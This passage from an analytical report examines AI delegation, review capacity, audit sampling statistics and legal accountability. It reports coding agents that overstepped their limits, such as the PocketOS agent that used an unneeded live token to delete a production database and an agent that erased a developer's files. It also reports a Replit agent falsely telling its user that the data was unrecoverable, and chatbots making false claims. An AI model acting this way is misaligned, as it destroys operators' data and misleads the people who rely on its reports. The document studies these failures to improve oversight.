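The agent then made a second error by telling Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he believed at first. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin did recover the data, and he told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's. An operator should learn how to restore its data before an incident, and from a source other than the agent.

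Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and restricting the agent to the development one by default. Replit's current documentation says that changes made during development "don't directly modify live data". The company also made restoring easier and announced a planning-only mode for the agent, though SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. The separate database is the more important fix, because it protects live data even when the model fails to follow an instruction.

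Nine months later, another agent deleted a live database with a credential it didn't need for its task. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was working on a staging environment, a copy for testing. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this one command removed the live database and the backups in the same volume, and caused a 30-hour outage.

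PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway had required no confirmation before the deletion, and that his newest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explained that people had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through its dashboard, but programs that sent the same command directly did not. Tom's Hardware took this explanation as an admission of some responsibility. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

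PocketOS had asked the agent to work on the test copy, but the token also worked on the live system. In practice, an agent has whatever authority its credentials give it. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. Railway's new delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse if someone noticed within two days.

Both companies got their data back. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who was less fortunate. According to his since-deleted Reddit post, an agent removed 48,218 of his working files in under two minutes. He had told it to work only on copies, but the test folder contained links to the originals, and the agent followed them when it cleaned up. It also destroyed the files' stored history, and he apparently had no copy elsewhere.

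### A refunded report and invented speech

AI errors can also reach people through documents they rely on. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its welfare compliance rules. Letters the department later released show that it had agreed to Deloitte's use of specific AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and complete and format citations. It confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to errors in its report.

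The final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist told the department that a welfare academic had found references to works that did not exist, including two books whose supposed author confirmed that she had never written them. As in the court cases of invented citations, nobody seems to have looked the books up. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause.

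Deloitte supplied a corrected version on 26 September, which disclosed the agreed use of AI. It refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, according to a political party's press release about evidence given to the Australian Senate, The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original, to make further corrections. Deloitte maintained in September that its corrections did not affect any finding. If so, the findings never depended on those sources, though readers would have assumed they did.

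Speech recognition can put invented text into a medical record. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran recorded speech through OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, and found entirely invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. They judged that 38% of these inventions could do harm, for instance by adding violence the speaker never mentioned. Whisper invented more when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) tend to do. The tests date from 2023, so the rates may not hold for current products.

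The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians were using a note-taking tool that the company Nabla had based on Whisper. The tool had limited authority, since it drafted notes that a clinician had to approve. But Nabla erased the original recordings, citing data safety, so nobody could later compare a note with what the patient had said, and a clinician had only her memory to check it against. Nabla said that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. The obvious fix is to keep each recording until someone has checked the note, and perhaps longer for a sample, although storing recordings of consultations carries a privacy risk. Neither the study nor the news report traced an injury to an invented sentence, so this evidence shows only how harm could happen.

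### Review at twice the volume

Software companies log every change and review, so they are a good place to study what happens to checking when AI multiplies the amount of work. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

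By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected the whole company, and estimated that AI increased output by a factor of about 1.5. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly.

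Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so these figures don't show that review had kept pace. The table applies the study's review percentages to that growth, assuming the earlier percentages held in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
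| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Automated reviewers checked many of the changes that people didn't, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The steady revert rate is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers caught errors, because developers revert a change only after someone notices that it is bad, so an undiscovered security hole doesn't affect the rate. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects and outages and that they can't rule out some loss of quality. They also found no increase in bug fixes, relative to new features, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they couldn't link each fix to the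 lines it repaired. Nobody planted faults in the code, so the study doesn't measure what share of faults human or automated reviewers catch.

Reviews are scarce in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI got no outside review or comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. AI is only part of the explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people who run fleets of agents had only about 50% of their pull requests reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and now have fewer than 30% reviewed.

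Evidence on the resulting failures is weaker. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations said AI code had caused them an outage. A firm that merges thousands of changes a month is counted even if only one of them caused an outage, so the figure can't show whether AI code fails more often than code written by people.

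### When two checks count as one

By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, and automated reviewers were reading most of them. A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. If the second misses 60% of the errors that the first let through, 12% get past both, which is three times what an operator would expect from multiplying the two rates.

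Language models tend to make the same errors, probably in part because developers train them on similar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying the checking model from another vendor therefore helps less than it seems to. The test questions had fixed answers, so the overlap may be higher or lower on work such as a clinic's letters.

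The same problem arises when many firms use one model. If fifty clinics use the same model and an update makes it misread one hospital's letters, they all start making the same mistake at once, whereas clinics with their own ways of reading letters would make mistakes on different patients at different times. A pharmacist who might have queried one unusual dose could see a dozen like it that week and conclude that doctors had changed their practice. A clinic that compared its error rate with its neighbours' would also find nothing wrong.

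People can also make the same errors as a model, as the Spanish family doctors did when they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without having seen its answer. The independence of a second check depends mostly on the evidence it uses. Looking up a case in a database of judgments doesn't depend on any model's output, and neither does calling the patient to ask what the hospital told her. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about research agents, which succeeded most clearly where a program could test the result or a proof checker could verify it. An operator that still wants a second model can test both models on the same known errors and count how many both miss.

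### What can be undone

People who favour controls on the system reply that an operator needn't catch every error if it can contain the ones it misses. It can release a new version in stages, enforce permissions outside the model, and ensure that someone can undo the model's actions. The two database cases support enforcing permissions this way, because written instructions did not stop either agent, whereas a separate database or a narrower token would have. The limit also has to apply to the software that acts, and Knight Capital's did not.

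But access rules would have let the wrong dose through, because the system was supposed to write doses into the record. Singapore's proposed checkpoint could pass a misread invoice in the same way.

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version a small share of the work and increases that share if the version performs well. Suppose an update raises the error rate on hospital letters from 1% to 10%. If the new version handles all 200 letters a day, it makes about 20 errors on the first day. If it handles only ten, it makes about one, and staff who check all ten against the originals have an 88% chance of encountering an error within two days. A rise from 1% to 2% would be much harder to detect at ten letters a day, so staged release protects best against large rises in the error rate. The method also depends on staff checking the letters, since the software would not report a fault.

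Undoing an error works well when the error is only in data. A clinic can restore yesterday's list of medicines, but it can't take back a tablet that the patient has swallowed. Money paid to a fraudster may be unrecoverable once he has withdrawn it. A law firm can't make the other side forget a privileged document it has emailed them, and an army can't undo a missile strike.

The operator can sometimes delay an action's final effect so that a mistake can still be reversed. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, and a clinic could similarly hold prescription renewals for patients who still have a week's tablets. Holding an urgent antibiotic that long could kill someone, so the operator has to sort its tasks by how long each can safely wait.

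Even a harmless delay helps only if someone discovers the error before the delay ends. Lemkin and Crane found out quickly because a missing database is hard to overlook. But seven weeks passed between the date of Deloitte's report and the journalist's enquiry, and the patient in the example took the wrong dose for two weeks before anyone asked. A 48-hour delay would have expired long before either discovery. Containment is therefore more convincing for failures that stop something from working than for wrong outputs that look right. To catch the second kind, an operator relying on a delay has to compare a sample of outputs with the original evidence before the delay ends.

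## How much evidence justifies removing a reviewer

When an operator audits only a sample of outputs, the rest take effect without review. Operators usually do this because reviewers have checked a series of cases and found nothing seriously wrong. That result is evidence of reliability, but it rules out much less than most people would guess.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of its outputs, and each output is independent of the others. The chance that a single output has no serious error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* in a row have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they would not reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,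 *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

Utah requires 250 cases before a group of drugs can leave prior approval. If all 250 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals, though the true rate may be much lower. A single serious error among the 250 would raise the limit to about 1.9%. The pilot's first two phases were originally planned to total 1,250 cases, which would lower the limit to 0.24% if all were clean.

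The same formula gives the chance that a trial will reveal a fault. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they see.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 250 cases | In 1,250 cases | In 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% | 95% |

A trial of 250 cases is good at exposing a bad system but nearly useless for distinguishing a fairly safe one from a very safe one. A system that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 outputs, on average, would make none in 78% of such trials.

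These figures also assume that the cases are independent. Utah's 250 cases are prescriptions, not patients, and Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third. A system that doesn't know a patient has kidney disease may get both of her blood-pressure drugs wrong. If the system always got both of a patient's prescriptions right or both wrong, 250 prescriptions from 125 patients would count as only 125 independent cases, and the limit would be 2.4%.

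Dangerous cases may also be too rare for a trial to test adequately. Before Nolla's acne system can advance, it must never have missed a "hard stop" such as a pregnant patient. If 300 cases included nine pregnant patients and the system stopped all nine, its true miss rate could still be as high as 28%. An operator could add tests with simulated pregnant patients. If the system stopped all 300 in such a test, the upper limit would fall to 1%, but only for patients who mention their pregnancy in ways the testers anticipated.

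### What error rate to accept

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. No finite record could show that, and the company's application to the state relied on 500 urgent-care visits. The company reported no clinical hallucinations in those visits, which puts the upper limit on the hallucination rate at 0.6% by the rule of three.

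The acceptable error rate depends partly on volume. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argued in Fortune (2026) that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. A service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 240 serious errors at a rate of 0.24%, and ten at a rate of 0.01%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

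The obvious benchmark is the human error rate on the same task. In *Investigating the prevalence and causes of prescribing errors in general practice* (2012), a report for Britain's medical regulator, Avery and colleagues had pharmacists check 6,048 prescription items against patients' records. They found a severe error in about one item in 550. To show with the usual 95% confidence that software does no worse, an operator would need about 1,650 cases with no severe error, so Utah's 1,250 would fall a little short. The comparison is rough, because the study is old, comes from England and covers new prescriptions as well as renewals. But it suggests that an operator can realistically test whether software matches doctors, even if it can't test for an error rate of one in 10,000.

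A direct comparison of results with and without the reviewer is better still. The Swedish breast-screening trial in effect tested whether most mammograms still needed a second radiologist. It is probably the best evidence for removing a reviewer, although at least one radiologist still read every image.

### Why agreement is not correctness

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. Most pilots record how often reviewers agreed with the system, which is weaker evidence. The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently. It wants evaluators to check whether the system misses clinically significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or does worse for some groups of patients.

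A reviewer who sees only what the system gathered, as Doctronic's did, can agree with a wrong output because both are missing the same fact. One example of such a fact, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May memorandum, is a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant, since these drugs can trigger mania.

The reviewer may also follow the system's proposal when it is wrong, as many doctors did in the trials with planted errors. This makes the system more likely to pass a pilot that requires a minimum rate of agreement. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed renewals are wrong. A careful doctor stops 18 of them and queries 1% of the correct ones, so she agrees with the system 97.2% of the time. A careless doctor queries the same share of correct renewals but stops only six of the wrong ones, so he agrees 98.4% of the time. If the pilot requires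 more than 98% agreement, the system passes only with the careless doctor. A company that employs the reviewers and wants to advance to the next stage has no reason to replace him.

A system can also pass by chance. Legion's first pass mark, more than 98% agreement over 250 requests, allows up to four disagreements. A system whose long-run agreement rate was only 97% would pass about one time in eight. A disagreement over paperwork also lowers the percentage as much as one over a dangerous dose.

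Disagreement between the software and a clinician doesn't prove that the software is wrong. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's copy of the application, experts who reviewed the mismatches judged that the software had performed better in 36.1% of them. Because so many diagnoses differed, the study's 99.2% match on treatment plans is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers defined a match.

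### Better ways to find out who was right

An operator gets better evidence if the reviewer decides before seeing the software's proposal. For example, a doctor reads the patient's full record and writes down whether she would renew the drug. A second doctor does the same, and the operator compares their answers with each other and with the software's. If the two doctors agree 94% of the time, nobody should expect the software to agree with either of them 99% of the time. The State of Utah's comparison of these agreement rates is useful only if the doctors decide independently.

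When the doctor and the software give different answers, a panel can decide which was right without knowing which came from the software. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, disagreements in Doctronic's pilot already get a further review and a risk score under an established academic method. The panel should also examine a random sample of cases where the doctor and the software agree, because these will include any errors they share.

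Outcomes are the most convincing evidence where they exist, since they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the decision, but they are slow and noisy. Suppose 2% of patients on a group of drugs go into hospital within three months, whoever renews the prescription. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%, researchers would need nearly 14,000 patients in each of two groups. A pilot of a few hundred patients is too small for this, although researchers can use it to look for more common warning signs, such as an abnormal blood test after a renewal. Some outcomes in law and finance are much quicker to check, such as whether a payment reached the right account.

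Independent auditors reduce the conflict of interest but may still lack the missing information. Utah says that outside auditing firms and academic health organisations review de-identified decision logs from its newer pilots and test the guardrails. An auditor who reads only the log lacks the same information as the company's own doctor. Checking 300 renewals against patients' complete records and finding no serious error would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 1%, and would be better evidence than several thousand agreements.

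### When the record expires

A system's track record covers only the version, task and users it came from. A new model, a rewritten prompt or a tool that reads a different database can change the system's answers.

Changes in who uses the system are easier to overlook. The Utah office concedes in its May memorandum that patients select themselves into the pilot in ways nobody yet understands. The first few hundred may be younger, healthier or better at describing their medicines than those who come later through an insurer. The office has also heard favourable anecdotes about the tool's support for several languages. If most of the reviewed conversations were in English, they are poor evidence of how the tool handles a patient who describes her dizziness in Spanish. A record can also become outdated when neither the system nor its users have changed, for example when researchers discover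 a new drug interaction.

After a change to the assistant, the operator can rerun a fixed set of stored cases, as a bank might for its agents, and have doctors judge only those where the decision changed. If 30 decisions out of 2,000 change, doctors can review them in a morning. This takes less work than treating every change as a fresh start, which would also discourage companies from fixing faults. However, the comparison can't find errors that both versions make, and it can't fully replay a conversation, because the new version might have asked the patient different questions. After a large change, the operator therefore still needs some live cases under prior approval.

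The FDA can settle such matters in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer can include when it applies to sell a medical device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out how it will make and test each one, including the data it will use and the results the change must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

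An operator can use this method for a system that the agency doesn't regulate. A clinic's plan might let the vendor reword questions if the new version reaches the same decisions on the stored cases. For a new model, the plan might require the same test and another 250 renewals under prior approval. Letting the system change doses would require a new trial. The clinic should agree on the plan before it sees the first results, when nobody yet knows which update will be urgent or inconvenient to test.

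### Later audit as a sampling problem

Once an operator moves to sampling, each wrong output has only a small chance of being reviewed. If the operator reviews a share *s* of outputs and its auditors recognise a share *c* of the errors they see, an average of 1/(*s* × *c*) wrong outputs will take effect by the time the auditors catch one.

Suppose an update causes one wrong renewal a day, and auditors review renewals daily. If they check every renewal and recognise every error, they find an error on the first day. With a random 10% sample, they need ten days on average, and 29 days to be 95% sure of finding one. With a 5% sample, those figures become 20 and 59 days. If the auditors recognise only 70% of the errors they check, the average for a 10% sample rises to about 14 days.

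Auditors who check a purely random sample also spend most of their time on cases where little can go wrong. Of 1,000 renewals a month, perhaps 50 are for blood thinners. A random 10% sample would include about five of these. With the same effort, auditors could check all 50 and another 50 from the remaining 950. They should choose the second 50 at random, because some faults will appear where nobody thought to look. When the clinic estimates its overall error rate, it has to count each error in that second group 19 times, since those 50 cases represent all 950.

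The operator also needs to decide in advance what will bring back full review. In Utah's pilots of systems that start new treatments, a company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then review everything again. This rule is necessary, but waiting for an injury means catching errors late. If only one wrong renewal in 20 causes a reported injury, about 20 patients will have had a wrong renewal by the time the rule applies.

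One serious error in the sample, or one missed hard stop, should be enough to restore prior approval for the affected group of drugs until someone has found the cause. Minor errors need a numerical threshold, because a few will turn up by chance. Suppose auditors check 100 renewals a month and the clinic tolerates minor errors in 1% of them. If the threshold were two or more errors, the clinic would get a false alarm in about a quarter of months. Raising it to four or more would cut false alarms to about 2% of months, and would still catch a rise in the error rate to 5% about three-quarters of the time in the first month. The clinic can also watch the escalation rate, which takes no extra work to measure. If the system sent 28% of cases to a doctor last month and sends 12% this month, something has changed, even if no one has yet found a wrong renewal.

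None of these triggers works unless somebody is available to do the reviews. A clinic that checks 100 renewals a month needs ten times the capacity to check all 1,000. If it has let go the doctors who could do this, it can only stop the service, and staff may hesitate to act on a trigger when that would leave patients without tablets.

### The comparison with a newly licensed doctor

Supporters of wider autonomy object that nobody asks a new doctor for 30,000 error-free renewals. She passes her exams, trains under supervision for some years and then prescribes on her own, although her rate of serious errors is unknown. The Utah office made a similar argument when it declined to require full medical records, saying this would hold the AI to a "standard not currently met by several conventional channels". Waiting for the evidence also harms patients who can't get their medicine any other way.

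The objection is right about certainty, because if people who make a severe error once in 550 items are allowed to prescribe, it's hard to justify refusing software until it has proved itself twenty times safer. But when people handle prescriptions, there are safeguards that an error rate doesn't measure. The Utah office itself points out that a pharmacist giving an emergency refill can talk to the patient face to face and may remember her.

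Software can also concentrate errors, because one program may repeat the same mistake for every patient it handles. Suppose 100 doctors each renew 1,000 prescriptions a year, and one of them doesn't know about a dangerous interaction. Her ignorance affects at most her own 1,000 renewals. If one program handles all 100,000 and has the same gap, every patient with that combination of drugs is exposed. The expected number of errors could be the same in both cases if the program is as likely to have the gap as any one doctor, but the program's errors come all together or not at all. However, one correction fixes the program for every patient, whereas teaching one doctor does nothing for the other 99.

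This is a reason to limit how fast a system grows, more than to demand near-certainty before it starts. After *n* cases with no serious errors, the upper limit for the next *m* cases is about 3*m*/*n* serious errors. If each new stage is only as large as all the earlier ones combined, that limit stays at about three. Utah's original plan went from 250 patients to 1,000, which raised it to about 12. An operator that started with 250 cases and doubled the total at each stage would pass 30,000 after seven more stages. The cases count only if someone checks each one properly, which would take a little over 1,000 hours at two minutes per case. A company that renews prescriptions nationally can do that much checking, but a single clinic would have to pool its results with other clinics using the same version of the system for the same task.

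## Who answers when a delegated output does harm

An operator can never bring the upper limit on an assistant's error rate to zero, however many error-free cases it collects. If it keeps delegating, some serious errors will eventually take effect, and people will ask who is accountable. They may mean who can explain the decision, who had the power to change it, who bears the legal consequences, or who must put things right for the person harmed.

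### One false answer, four kinds of accountability

A company can be held liable for false statements its chatbot makes, as a German case shows. Aesthetify offers minor cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors also work there as doctors. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment. Neither man has completed specialist training, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the company and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026.

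Nobody explained why the chatbot gave that answer. The company said it couldn't tell whether the cause was the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination. The contractor that built the chatbot was probably best placed to find out, but the company had the power to change the answer. After the complaint, it had the chatbot switched off and then revised so that it could no longer use the German word for a medical specialist.

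The company also bore the legal consequences. It must stop making the claims, pay €260 towards the association's costs of sending the warning letter, and pay the costs of the case. If it breaks the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000, or its directors face detention. But a patient who booked a treatment because she believed the chatbot gets nothing from the order and would have to bring her own claim.

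An operator that names a doctor as "accountable" for its AI system may have settled only who gets disciplined. It still has to decide who will investigate an error, who can switch the system off, and who will contact affected patients.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

Holding the person closest to the output responsible can also be unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

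One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the tank that mattered, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water, when there was too little. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

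Elish's later example is closer to live supervision of AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver did fail at her job of watching the road, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly, which was to monitor a machine that nearly always worked without help.

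The person nearest to a failure doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technician could not have known about the malfunction, and that investigators had worked on the case for months before it became public. An operator's staff are therefore probably most at risk of blame in the first days after a harmful error, when the reviewer's name is on the record and nobody has yet examined the software. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, but the two affect each other, since people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

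Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that most of the evidence shows people can't do what the policies ask. He argues that the policies do harm because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it.

His most telling example comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators and said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If that figure is right, an investigator who trusted a match was careless, but so was whoever gave officers the system.

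Green also objects to the reasoning of Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to see a computer-generated risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. If the score never changes a sentence, it has no use. If it does change some, the worry about whether it is accurate and fair remains, despite the judge's discretion. A hospital that says its AI "only advises" faces the same dilemma.

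### Whether somebody still has to be named

Defenders of named reviewers can reply that without one, nobody may answer for the harm at all. A doctor's signature at least gives the patient someone to start with. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe how nobody could end up answerable for harm done by an AI agent. Many people each control part of what the agent does, it acts faster than anyone can intervene, and the law was written for people who make decisions one at a time. After a failure, the vendor can blame the operator's settings, the operator can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the user's instructions.

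Both sides are partly right. Green would keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. Medsker and Virmani stress that people chose the agent's objectives and permissions, and that calling it "autonomous" hides those choices. The reply is a good argument for naming somebody, but not necessarily the reviewer. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, the software executive Donna Wilczek puts the alternative well: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake."

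A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for the part of the work she controls. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control to act. A doctor who has the patient's record and ten minutes to review an order meets both conditions. If she has a queue of sixty orders and sees only the software's summary, the person who designed the queue should answer for most of what she misses.

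### The operator and its chatbot

Courts in several countries have begun to decide who answers for what an AI system tells the public. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

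Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

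The German court reached a similar result by applying a stricter standard. It treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct, so the association didn't have to prove carelessness. The judges rejected the argument that nobody could see inside the system, because the company had chosen to use it and could limit what it said. The speed of the repair counted against the company because it proved how much control the company had. It also didn't help the company that a contractor had built the chatbot from accurate material. The company argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges replied that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines err less than humans, and that the company would hardly have installed the chatbot if it expected customers to disbelieve it. They left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with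 a leading question.

CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded in June that the ruling was not final, because Aesthetify may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A lower court in Munich took the same position on search engines at the end of May. It held in LG München I (2026) that AI-generated overviews are the search company's own content, so the company is directly liable for false statements about businesses in those overviews.

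A Chinese case seems to have had the opposite result. A chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, insisted it was right, promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI system has no legal status of its own and that the developer had never authorised it to make promises on the company's behalf. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, says the court classed generative AI as a service and not a product, so the user had to show that the provider was at fault, not just that the answer was false.

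These rulings can be reconciled by looking at what each chatbot was deployed to do. The Chinese developer ran a general chatbot that answered questions about a university it did not run. Air Canada and Aesthetify deployed theirs to answer customers' questions about their own fares and doctors, and could easily have checked the answers. An operator in a regulated industry will nearly always be in the same position as those two companies. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots. That fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one, which was based on a lack of reasonable care. DLA Piper found no similar American decision by June 2026.

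Section 1714.46 of California's civil code, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the fault. A clinic sued over harm from a bad software update could therefore still blame its vendor.

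### The professional who disagreed with the software

A professional's liability usually depends on negligence, which means failing to do what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. Courts have sanctioned lawyers whose filings cited cases that a chatbot invented. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation can't defend herself simply by saying that it came from software, because she is the one who owes the patient a duty of care. She may also be liable if she ignores a recommendation that turns out to be right.

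Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge a radiologist who misses a diagnosis with or without AI, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults acted as mock jurors in a case where a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had used no AI, in others the AI had missed the problem too, and in others the AI had flagged it. Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged the problem than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, their verdicts were much the same as without AI, so agreeing with the software gave the radiologist little protection. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when told how often the AI was wrong.

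Participants read short descriptions alone, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, so the result is a poor predictor of real verdicts. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, and the experiment can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm.

Radiologists may act on the risk of being sued for overruling software even if they aren't certain how a jury would decide. Suppose the software flags 100 scans, of which five show cancer. A radiologist who recalls all 100 patients causes 95 unnecessary follow-ups, but those patients are unlikely to sue. If she dismisses 90 flags and one of those patients has cancer, the patient's lawyer has a record showing that the software had flagged the scan and she overruled it. Her safest course is to accept every flag, but then the hospital is paying for a review that doesn't remove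 any false positives.

In other work, the same fear of liability makes reviewers too cautious. A doctor who approves a prescription renewal puts her name on the order. If she holds it back and asks for another blood test, the patient may go without tablets for a week, but that harm is harder to trace to her, so she has a reason to override correct renewals. Whether liability makes a reviewer too compliant or too cautious depends on which mistakes would leave evidence against her.

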